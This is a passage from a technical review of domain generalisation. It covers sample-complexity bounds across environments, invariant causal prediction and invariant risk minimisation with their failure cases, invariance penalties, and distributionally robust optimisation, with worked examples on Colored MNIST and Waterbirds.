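Dwork and colleagues describe their goal as good performance on every environment in the family, but the theorem guarantees it only for all but a share $\gamma$ of the environments that the same source would produce. Even that guarantee has a probability $\delta$ of failing because the training environments happened to be unrepresentative. In the remaining share, the error can be as high as 100%, and a hospital that wants to use the model can't tell from the theorem whether it is in that share.

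### Limits on the average error

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, a later version of the paper by Li and colleagues, ask how far any method could improve on ERM. They measure excess risk, the gap between a learned predictor's average risk over the source and that of the best predictor in the class. With $n$ environments and $m$ examples from each, the excess risk of ERM is at most of order

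$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

More examples from the same hospitals shrink only the first term. Halving the second term takes four times as many hospitals. Gouk and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate for the hardest problems. In one such problem, each environment contains a single repeated input, so a thousand examples from it carry no more information than one.

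They reach similar conclusions under two stronger assumptions. If no two environments are more than $\sigma$ apart, an alternative bound replaces the second term with $\sigma$, which helps when there are few environments. If every environment contains the same inputs in different proportions, and the ratio of those proportions is bounded, the second term disappears. One environment can then suffice, given enough data and a class that contains the true labelling rule. In the earlier example of importance weighting, the largest weight was 3.5, for older patients. If the two hospitals differ only in their patients' ages, a model with 2% error at the training hospital has at most 3.5 × 2% = 7% error at the new one.

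Their conclusion that no general-purpose method can substantially outperform ERM depends on an assumption made in all three settings, that the relation between label and input is the same in every environment. This excludes Colored MNIST. The comparison also covers only the hardest problem in each setting and ignores constant factors, so a method that uses correct knowledge about a particular problem may still outperform ERM.

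The training objective also affects what can be promised. Dwork and colleagues describe one predictor with 30% error in every environment and another with no errors in half the environments and 50% error in the rest. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) would select the second because its average error is lower, at 25%. A developer who needs at most 30% error in nearly every environment would need the first.

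Li and colleagues show how to turn the average risk across environments into a statement about most of them. For at least a share $1-\kappa$ of environments, the risk is at most the average plus $\sqrt{(1-\kappa)/\kappa}$ standard deviations. If the average error is 10% and the standard deviation between environments is 5 percentage points, at least 95% of environments have an error of at most about 32%. But the bound requires the standard deviation over the whole source, which is hard to estimate well from a few training environments.

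Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a lower bound on the number of training environments needed, even with unlimited data from each. In their hard case, the right label for an input varies at random between environments, so each environment provides only one noisy observation of which label is more common. Reaching an excess error of $\varepsilon$ can then require a number of environments proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The seven datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used have three to six environments each.

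Wang and colleagues also trained models on versions of Colored MNIST with more environments, choosing the strength of the colour correlation uniformly at random for each. In the test environment, where colour carried no information, ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with 4 training environments to 72.3% with 10 and 74.4% with 192, close to the 75% maximum achievable from shape alone.

The way they drew the environments explains much of this. Colour is as likely to agree with the label as to disagree, so over many environments the correlations cancel out in the pooled data. With four equal-sized environments, colour or its reverse still has a 1 in 12 chance of predicting the pooled labels better than shape does, but with 192 the chance is negligible. The experiment therefore supports collecting many environments when the source is balanced in this way. If colour agreed with the label in most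 of the source's environments, collecting more of them would make ERM more likely to follow colour.

### How much data each environment needs

The single-author preprint *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, September 2026) derives the number of examples required from each environment. This number falls as the number of environments, $n$, grows, but never below a floor. With the paper's illustrative constants and a target excess error of 0.1, it is roughly $921/n + 50$, or about 142 examples per environment with 10 environments and 59 with 100.

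The proof relies on the unjustified assumption that one classifier trained on the pooled data does at least as well, on average, as each environment's own best classifier. This assumption fails when two environments have the same inputs and opposite labels. Each environment then has a perfect classifier, but any single classifier has an average error of 50%, however many examples there are.

Whether each environment must supply a minimum number of examples seems to depend on the goal. For the average risk, the bound that Gouk and colleagues derive goes to zero even with one example per environment, as long as the number of environments grows. The method that Dwork and colleagues analyse has to estimate the error in each environment separately, so it needs a reasonable number of examples from each.

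The second preprint, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), argues that stronger regularisation (a larger penalty on complex predictors) gives better guarantees when data are scarce. Gouk and colleagues also recommend heavy regularisation for new environments, but the preprint's central inequality is too strong. For 100 environments with one example each and a predictor that is right half the time, the inequality puts the probability of 55 or more errors at no more than $e^{-5000}$. The true probability is about 18%, the same as for 55 or more heads in 100 fair coin flips.

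The error bounds in both preprints include a term for the distance between the training and test environments, which more training data of the same kind cannot remove. Both use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the bounds exceed 1 once the average distance passes about 0.35, so they no longer limit the error rate.

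### Environments chosen by convenience

All the results for random environments assume, as Gouk and colleagues put it, that a domain is equally likely to appear in training and at test. Developers rarely collect data that way. In medicine, they use hospitals that have digital records and staff with time to help, often large research hospitals. Dwork and colleagues say they were motivated by the problem of transferring medical research from such institutions to remote communities.

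Suppose a model passes at 29 randomly chosen research hospitals, but 40% of the hospitals that will use it are remote clinics. The developer can be 95% confident that the model fails at fewer than 10% of research hospitals. But the model might still fail at every clinic, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 46%. Passing at 299 research hospitals would lower that upper limit only to about 41%.

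Partial coverage is less damaging if the developer knows how the sample differs from the intended users. Suppose at most 10% of hospitals in the population sampled would see failures. If no kind of hospital is more than three times as common among users as in that population, the limit among users is 30%. But if the users include remote clinics and the sample could never have included one, no multiple of the 10% limit is guaranteed to hold.

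Choosing environments for convenience also makes them less independent. If the 29 hospitals belong to three chains, and all hospitals in a chain share scanners and procedures, they may amount to little more than three independent draws. With no failures in three draws, we can rule out only failure rates above 63% at 95% confidence.

A developer who can list the intended sites can avoid both problems by choosing test sites from the list at random. This does not account for changes over time, such as a new disease.

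The other two assumptions do not require random sampling, and choosing environments deliberately can be better for them. If 5% of environments have reversed colours, it takes 59 random draws for a 95% chance of including one. An engineer who suspects that colour is misleading can add such an environment at once, and a rule that follows colour would have a large error there. But deliberate choice only works for changes that someone has thought of.

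## Does training for invariance carry over to unseen environments?

Invariance methods are meant to find misleading features without anyone naming them in advance. They compare the training environments, keep the features that relate to the label in the same way in all of them, and discard the rest. Researchers hope that a relation that held in several different environments will also hold in a new one.

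### Invariant causal prediction

The idea rests on the causal assumption that environments share a mechanism. An intervention, meaning an outside change to how some variable comes about, leaves the relation between a label and its causes intact unless it acts on the label itself, as a vaccine acts on a disease. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction*, reversed this reasoning and used stability across environments to search for causes:

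1. Take every subset of the input variables, including the empty one.
2. Test whether the label depends on the subset in the same way in every training environment.
3. Keep only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

Their assumptions include linear relations, no hidden common causes and no intervention on the label. If these hold, everything the procedure keeps is a true cause, with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%.

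The procedure can still miss causes. *FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) gives an example in which the label is the sum of two inputs and some noise, all independent and with the same distribution in every environment. Every subset of the inputs passes, including the empty one, so the procedure keeps no inputs, even though the two inputs explain two thirds of the label's variance. Li and Zhang's method instead picks the most accurate option that passes.

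Even a correct list of causes doesn't always give the better predictor. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, repeats a small regression problem that he and his co-authors first used in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. In environment $e$,

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, e^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, e^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1)$$

so $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in every environment. A regression on both inputs gives weights of $1/(e^2+1)$ and $e^2/(e^2+1)$, which change with the environment. Lopez-Paz concludes that the second kind of regression fails to generalise.

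Whether the regression on both inputs fails depends on the new environment. Fitted at $e = 1$, it has weights of one half each, and its squared error elsewhere is $(e^2+1)/4$. The causal regression has a squared error of $e^2$, which is far better at $e = 0.1$ (0.01 against 0.25) but far worse at $e = 3$ (9 against 2.5). The main advantage of the causal regression is that changes to $X_2$ cannot affect its error. If a faulty sensor reads $X_2$ ten units too high, the squared error of the regression on both inputs rises by 25.

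### What has to match across environments

Searching subsets is impractical for photographs, because no single pixel is a cause of the label. The learner has to construct its own features $\Phi(x)$ from an input $x$. A method can require these features to have the same distribution in every environment, as Muandet and colleagues do, or to have the same distribution across environments within each class. It can instead require that the same classifier on top of the features be optimal in every environment.

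Different features meet these requirements. In the influenza example, a symptom is equally common among infected patients in summer and winter, but infection is more common in winter. For smoking, suppose a disease affects 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers everywhere, while 50% of patients smoke at one hospital and 20% smoke at another. Smokers then make up 80% of the diseased patients at the first hospital and 50% at the second.

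| What must stay the same | Colour in Colored MNIST | Influenza symptom, summer and winter | Smoking, two hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the features, $p(\Phi(x))$ | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Distribution within each class, $p(\Phi(x) \mid y)$ | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Label given the features, $p(y \mid \Phi(x))$ | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

Matching whole feature distributions allows a model to use colour, as alignment does in domain adaptation. Matching feature distributions within each class suits features that the label causes, such as symptoms, when only the frequency of the label changes. Requiring the same classifier in every environment suits features that cause the label. An engineer therefore needs some idea of how the data arise before choosing a method, because the wrong one can discard the features worth keeping.

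### Invariant risk minimisation and its penalty

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues built on the causal assumption, uses the requirement in the last row. Its objective has two levels. The inner level requires that, in each training environment, no other classifier on the features $\Phi$ has a lower risk than the chosen classifier $w$. The outer level picks the pair of $\Phi$ and $w$ with the lowest total risk among those that meet this constraint. Lopez-Paz notes that, with cross-entropy loss and no limits on $w$, the constraint means that the environment carries no further information about the label once the features are known.

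Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, so the classifier that minimizes it must give correct probabilities. In Colored MNIST, the log-odds in favour of the label that colour indicates are $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in the first training environment and $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in the second, so no single classifier based on colour is optimal in both. For shape, the log-odds are $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$ in both environments, so only shape passes the invariance test.

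Whether IRM rejects colour depends on the loss function. Under 0–1 loss, which counts only wrong answers, the best colour-based rule in both training environments is "predict 1 for red", since colour is right more than half the time in each. Colour would therefore pass the invariance test, and IRM would select it because it has lower error.

Solving one optimisation problem inside another is hard for neural networks, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version called IRMv1:

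$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training environments, $\Phi$ outputs the whole prediction, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, call $w$ a dummy classifier because training keeps it at 1. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how the risk in environment $e$ would change if all predictions were scaled up or down slightly. If it is zero in every environment, a small change to the predictions' overall confidence would not improve them in any environment. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes a non-zero gradient.

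In Colored MNIST, the penalty for using colour is small. The best predictor for the pooled data uses both shape and colour, and its total cross-entropy over the two environments is about 0.71, against 1.12 for shape alone. It is slightly overconfident in the first environment and slightly underconfident in the second, so its squared gradients add up to only 0.0067. When this penalty is multiplied by $\lambda$ and added to the cross-entropy, the shape predictor has the lower total only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 62. With a large penalty weight, Arjovsky and colleagues reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed, compared with 17.1% for ERM and a maximum of 75% for shape alone.

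### Too few environments

IRM's success on Colored MNIST depends on having only one unstable feature, which differs between two environments. Suppose instead there are two unstable features. Each equals the label, coded as −1 or 1, times some strength, plus noise of variance 1. The strengths are 3 and 1 in one training environment, and 1 and 3 in the other. Each feature is unstable, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both environments, so it meets IRM's constraint exactly. In a new environment with strengths of −3 and −1, the sum predicts the wrong label.

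This sum would fail in a third training environment with strengths of 2 and 0.5, and no other weighted sum of the two features would pass in all three. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general version for data of this kind. If the environments outnumber the unstable features and differ enough, IRM with linear features finds the stable predictor. With fewer environments, a predictor that uses unstable features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower risk than the stable one. The datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each have only a handful of environments, which is few for photographs that vary in lighting, background, viewpoint and much else.

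Training nonlinear models on more environments doesn't guarantee that invariance will carry over to unseen ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that relies on stable features for inputs like those in training and on unstable features for all others. Almost all training inputs are of the first kind, so the predictor's penalty is close to zero and its risk is close to that of the stable predictor. In an environment far enough from the training ones, nearly all inputs are of the second kind, and it predicts much as ERM would. The result shows that such a predictor exists, though training may not find it.

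### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two binary features and showed that the penalty used in practice can accept predictors that the full IRM constraint rejects. More varied environments would not fix this problem.

The effect appears with the same colouring if the label noise is lowered from 25% to 10%, so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the predictor is trained with squared error on labels of −1 and 1. A predictor can then use colour and still have zero gradient in both training environments. It does so by outputting about 0.96 in the direction that shape and colour both indicate when they agree, and about 0.29 in the direction of shape when they conflict.

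| Predictor | Average squared error in training | Squared error at test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Mixed predictor with zero penalty | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Shape alone | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The mixed predictor and the shape predictor both have zero penalty, so the IRMv1 objective is lower for the mixed one at every value of $\lambda$. The mixed predictor still classifies as accurately as the shape predictor because it always predicts the class that shape indicates. Its confidence is badly wrong, though. When the two features agree at test, it outputs 0.96 but is right only half the time.

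This happens because one multiplier yields only one equation per environment, which is too few to determine how the predictor should treat agreement and conflict. Under the full IRM constraint, a rival classifier could adjust those two cases separately, so the mixed predictor would be ruled out. No such predictor exists when label noise is above about 14.6%, so the problem could not have appeared in the original Colored MNIST, which has 25% label noise. Kamath and colleagues also found cases in which IRMv1 does worse than ERM in new environments, and they report that IRM is very sensitive to sampling error.

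### Do causal predictors transfer better?

All these failures concern how to find stable features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested whether using such features would help in new environments. For 16 prediction tasks with tabular data from areas such as health, employment and education, they used knowledge of each subject to select the inputs that plausibly cause the label. They then trained some predictors on only those inputs and others on all inputs, and tested both in environments absent from training.

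The predictors that used all inputs were more accurate in every task, in both the training environments and the new ones. Their accuracy also dropped no more in the new environments than that of the predictors restricted to causal inputs. Nastl and Hardt checked that the result did not depend on a few inputs being wrongly classified as causal or non-causal. Methods designed to discover causes or invariant features did no better than the causal inputs Nastl and Hardt had selected themselves.

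This is consistent with the causal theory, which guarantees protection against severe interventions but not typical ones. It suggests that in these tasks the relations between the label and the non-causal inputs changed too little to make those inputs harmful. Datasets also rarely record all the causes of an outcome, and a non-causal input can partly substitute for a missing cause.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, offer a similar explanation for why ERM often does well on realistic benchmarks. They say that the available environments usually do not identify the stable features, and that a predictor restricted to those features may be weak in the environment where it is used. They then ask how much causal knowledge helps when an engineer also has a few labelled examples from the target environment.

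Their example is a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom is known to differ between the source and target populations, and the other might. The engineer therefore has two candidate predictors, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the uncertain symptom. The engineer has plenty of source data to train both and needs the target examples only to choose between them.

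For linear regression, what matters is the margin $\Delta$, the difference in target risk between the best candidate and another. With $k$ candidates and $n$ labelled target examples, a good choice requires roughly

$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\log k}{n}$$

along with enough source data and a limited change in the inputs. For a margin of 0.01 this means on the order of 100 target examples, leaving aside constants and the logarithm. Ordinary cross-validation may need on the order of 10,000, since it can require a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In favourable cases, the number of target examples needed grows only with the number of inputs $d$, instead of with $d/\varepsilon$ for an excess error of $\varepsilon$.

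If the margin is below the threshold, no algorithm can reliably pick the better of two candidates, even with unlimited source data. A wrong choice then does little harm, since the candidates differ only by the margin. Kostin and colleagues also show that larger shifts in the causal mechanisms produce larger margins in linear models, so causal knowledge should help most when the shift is large. That fits the results of Nastl and Hardt if the shifts in their tasks were mild. But the method needs labels from the target, so it cannot help with an environment that nobody has sampled.

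### Stable features in medical images

In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) studied segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour in a three-dimensional scan. They used a frozen network called anatomix, trained entirely on synthetic images, to extract features that change little with the scanner or imaging technique. A segmentation model trained on these features alone did not outperform one trained on the raw images with extensive data augmentation.

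The size of the problem varied greatly with the type of shift. Diaz and colleagues measured results by the Dice score, which runs from 0 (no overlap between the predicted and true regions) to 100 (a perfect match). ERM scored 83.0 on prostate scans from new sites, but only 24.6 on brain arteries scanned with a different imaging technique. An existing method based on strong augmentation raised the artery score to 37.6, but the prostate score only to 84.1.

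One proposed method gives the model both the raw image and the stable features, and hides some of these inputs at random during training. This makes the model learn to use the stable features too. Otherwise, it relies on the raw image, which predicts well in training. The method reportedly produced strong gains across several kinds of shift.

Their theoretical argument for keeping the raw image does not show that unstable features help in unseen environments. They prove that in any given environment, the best predictor that uses both stable and unstable features has a lower risk than the best one that uses stable features alone. But that predictor may differ from one environment to the next, and nobody can fit it to an unseen one. Unstable features improve results in a new environment only if some of their relationship to the label carries over. In Colored MNIST, colour is right 90% of the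 time in the second training environment and 10% of the time at test, so no fixed rule can average more than 75% accuracy across those two, which is what shape alone achieves.

### Stronger penalties

Invariance methods also need a penalty weight, and the best value is hard to know without data from the target. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) varied the weight on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. Their penalty matches feature distributions within each class, so this is not a test of IRM. They also trained a probe, a separate classifier that predicts an image's environment from its features.

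| Penalty weight | Difference between environments | Probe accuracy | Accuracy in the unseen environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.026 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.021 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

A moderate penalty improved accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, but the strongest one reduced it almost to 14%, the level of random guessing among seven classes. Yet the strongest penalty scored best on the measures of invariance. The features hardly differed between environments, and the probe identified the environment little more often than the 33% expected by chance with three training environments.

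Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that overly strong alignment removed information about the label. A network can also meet any matching requirement perfectly by giving every image the same features, and we would expect results like those in the table if training had moved towards that solution. Either way, a low discrepancy is poor evidence that a model will transfer. The gain at 0.01 is less certain than the collapse, because it comes from one diagnostic split of one dataset.

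They also increased the number of training environments from 3 to 17 while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The task combined rotated and coloured digits, and the method, CORAL, matched the covariances of features across environments. With the weakest penalty, accuracy peaked at 72.0% with nine environments and fell to 69.4% with 17. With the strongest, it peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8% with 17. They argue that each added environment rules out more features, including useful ones that only some environments share. The larger drop under stronger penalties supports this, but adding environments also left fewer images in each, which makes matching noisier. Without a curve for ERM, the two effects are hard to separate.

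To fix this, they let several small networks specialise and align each one only across the environments it handles. On PACS, the same architecture without alignment reached 89.1%, and aligning all environments lowered this to 87.1%. Selective alignment alone gave 89.0%. Only the full method, which adds terms that control how images are assigned to the networks, beat the model without alignment, reaching 90.9%.

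Other experiments differ on how sensitive results are to the weight. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a text classifier could use actors' names as a shortcut, and every IRM penalty weight from 10 to 100 made it rely on them less than ERM did. But the weight that reduced this reliance most did not give the best accuracy, and the highest weight made the names count in the opposite direction for positive examples. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) also reports that an intermediate weight worked best, using engine-wear data and one run at each weight.

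By contrast, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) found that increasing the weight tenfold, from 0.5 to 5, left accuracy flat in one setting and raised it by about four or five points in two others. Accuracy could still collapse at higher weights, since Nguyen and colleagues saw a collapse only at the top of a range that spanned a factor of 10,000. But the result does show that the weight can vary widely without reducing a method's accuracy.

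### Invariance of the wrong quantity

An invariance requirement can also fail because it applies to something other than the prediction. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied a feature-learning objective based on coding rate, which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the features at a given precision. It rewards features that are spread out over the whole dataset but compact within each class.

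An image network was trained this way on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. On test images with the opposite pairing, it recognised 57.1% of the landbirds but only 10.9% of the waterbirds. Combined accuracy was 46.8%, below chance.

They then analysed a simple case with one perfectly stable feature and one background feature that disagrees with the label with probability $\delta$. Features based only on the background fall short of the best possible coding value by

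$$\frac{1}{2} \log\left(1 + \frac{a^2}{1+a}\,\delta(1-\delta)\right)$$

where $a$ depends on the coding precision. With $a = 2$ and $\delta = 1\%$ in training, the background features reach about 95% of the best value. If the background then disagrees with the label 99% of the time at test, the classifier is wrong on 99% of the examples.

Zhou and colleagues added a requirement that the same coding operator be optimal in every training environment, and they report that the background features satisfy it exactly. This result is a reason for caution about the combination, but it should not count as a failure of IRM. If $\delta$ were 1% in one training environment and 2% in another, the background would support log-odds of 4.60 and 3.89, and IRM's constraint would rule it out. The coding requirement does not register this difference, much as 0–1 loss does not register it in Colored MNIST. However,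 if the background agreed perfectly with the label in every training environment, there would be no difference for IRM to detect either.

### Whether the environments vary the right features

Defenders of invariance reply that the method works when the features that will change later already vary across the training environments. Li and Zhang formally require that any representation that is unstable across the full set of environments, seen and unseen, differ between at least two training environments, either in its relation to the label or in its own spread. Under this condition, their method recovers the predictor one would choose knowing all the environments.

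Nobody can check the condition on the training data, because it concerns features that look stable in training but change later, and the data don't show which ones will change. An engineer can only judge from knowledge of the subject whether, for instance, the available hospitals differ in every way that future hospitals might.

The features also have to vary by enough. In a linear construction in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), the invariance penalty on a predictor is

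$$T = a^2\, \Delta_\mu^2\, \sigma_Y^4$$

where $a$ is the weight on the unstable feature, $\Delta_\mu$ is the largest difference between environments in how strongly that feature follows the label, and $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the label. Halving the difference between environments cuts the penalty to a quarter.

The same holds in Colored MNIST. If colour agreed with the label in 84% and 86% of the two sets of training images instead of 80% and 90%, ERM would rely on colour just as much, but the penalty would be 25 times smaller. For shape to beat the best pooled predictor, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 1,560 instead of about 62. It would also take about 2,500 images per environment, instead of about 100, for the gap in colour agreement to be two standard errors wide.

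The defenders' reply explains the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues on linear features well, since with too few environments some combination of unstable features looks stable. It also covers a background that never changes during training. It does not answer Kamath and colleagues, because in their example the environments vary colour as much as in the original problem and the practical penalty still allows a predictor that uses it. Nor does it explain why predictors did no better when Nastl and Hardt chose plausible causes by hand, or when Diaz and colleagues supplied nearly stable features directly. In those studies the learner did not have to find stable features by comparing environments, but the features it was given held too little information about the label for it to beat a model that also used everything else.

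Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited, and he calls the lack of a recipe for choosing environments a central obstacle. He attributes part of the problem to labels, which give only a few bits of information per example and so leave many explanations possible. He proposes applying the idea to language models, whose answers can include the reasoning behind them. He would ask a model which perspectives could change the answer to a question, have it answer from each one, and keep what the answers share. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. He offers this as a sketch without experiments, and he notes that several answers from one model can't reveal an error that runs through all its training data.

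## Does training for the worst case protect against unseen environments?

Invariance methods try to identify the stable features. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead looks for the predictor $f$ with the lowest value of $\max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} R^Q(f)$, its largest risk over a stated set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions. The result depends on $\mathcal{U}$. If the set contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as ERM. If it contains every distribution, the largest error rate is 100% for every predictor, so minimising it doesn't favour good predictors over bad ones. The minimised maximum is an upper limit on the deployment risk if the deployment environment belongs to the set, but gives no limit if the environment lies outside it.

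### Balls around the training distribution

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) write in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that earlier work on distributionally robust optimization (DRO) typically used a ball, meaning all distributions within some distance $r$ of the training distribution. There are two common ways to measure this distance.

An f-divergence measures how much one would have to reweight the training distribution $p$ to obtain a new distribution $q$. The best-known example is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(q/p)$ under $q$. A KL ball around $p$ can include distributions in which a rare type of patient is common, but not distributions with a type that never occurs under $p$, because their divergence would be infinite.

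A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. The ball can therefore include inputs that never occurred in training, such as a slightly darker version of every scan. The developer has to define the distance between any two inputs, and that definition determines which changes fit inside the ball.

### The worst fraction of examples

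Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of examples. Suppose a developer compares two models on ten patients, with $\alpha$ at 20%:

| Model | Loss on each of eight patients | Loss on each of the other two | Average loss | Average over the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.9 |

ERM prefers model A and CVaR prefers model B. A training program can calculate CVaR without sorting the examples, using

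$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0, \ell - t)\right] \right\}$$

For model B, the minimum is at $t = 0.6$, and the formula gives $0.6 + 5 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.9$.

CVaR is a form of DRO in which $\mathcal{U}$ contains every reweighting that gives no example more than $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight, here five times. It therefore limits the average loss of any group that makes up at least 20% of the data, even if nobody has identified the group. But the examples with the highest loss may be mislabelled or unpredictable, in which case training concentrates on errors that no model can avoid.

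### Mixtures of known groups

In Group DRO, the developer divides the training data into groups, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains all mixtures of them. A mixture's risk never exceeds that of its worst group, so the objective is to minimize the largest group risk. The groups can be environments, such as hospitals, or any other categories for which the developer has labels. The model doesn't need group labels at deployment.

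Sagawa and colleagues train the model and a set of group weights together. All groups start with equal weight, and training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on the example and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

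Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After one round, with one example from each group, the weights are about 48% and 52%. If the losses stayed the same for 50 rounds, the second group's weight would reach 98%. In practice, the extra weight lowers that group's loss until another group's loss is just as high. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the gap to the lowest possible worst-group risk shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover them.

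### The Waterbirds experiments

Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The four groups are the combinations of bird type and background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, with three training recipes:

| Recipe | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
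|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With the standard training recipe, both networks classified every training image correctly. The loss was close to zero in every group, so the group weights had little effect. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the men are blond, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group when predicting hair colour.

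A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every image, so it makes more errors in some groups than in others. Under the strong penalty, ERM's training accuracy on its worst group fell to 35.7%, while Group DRO's stayed at 97.5%. Regularisation therefore helped Group DRO but made ERM much worse on the rare groups.

Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and test. In the Group DRO model with the strong penalty, accuracy dropped 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To correct this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C = 2$, the value that worked best on validation data, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

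The comparison with regularised ERM exaggerates the benefit, because ERM did better without strong regularisation. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, ERM reached 63.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and Group DRO reached 91.4%. Sampling every group equally often gave 88.0%, so most of the gain came from knowing the groups rather than from the worst-case objective. The objective mattered more on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Equal sampling scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

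Group DRO can help even when the group labels aren't exact. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

None of these tests includes a new kind of environment, because the test images come from the same groups as the training images. The tests also use a validation set in which each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, which makes it easier to choose settings that suit the rare groups. A developer with only skewed data would have very few images of waterbirds on land to use when choosing settings.

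### Colored MNIST with different sets

In Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label reverses in the test environment, while shape is equally reliable everywhere. The table shows the largest error rates of the colour rule and the shape rule for each of several choices of $\mathcal{U}$.

| Set of distributions | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training data only | 15% | 25% |
| KL ball, $r = 0.1$ | 33% | 46% |
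| KL ball, $r = 1.4$ | 90% | 100% |
| Worst 20% of examples | 75% | 100% |
| Mixtures of the two training environments | 20% | 25% |
| Mixtures of four groups defined by colour and label | 100% | 25% |

Group DRO with the training environments as groups chooses colour over shape, because colour's worst training error is 20% and shape's is 25%. With cross-entropy loss, it moves all the weight to the first environment, where a predictor that uses colour has the higher loss. The result is the same as training on that environment alone, so the second environment has no influence on the predictor, even though comparing the two would show that colour is unstable.

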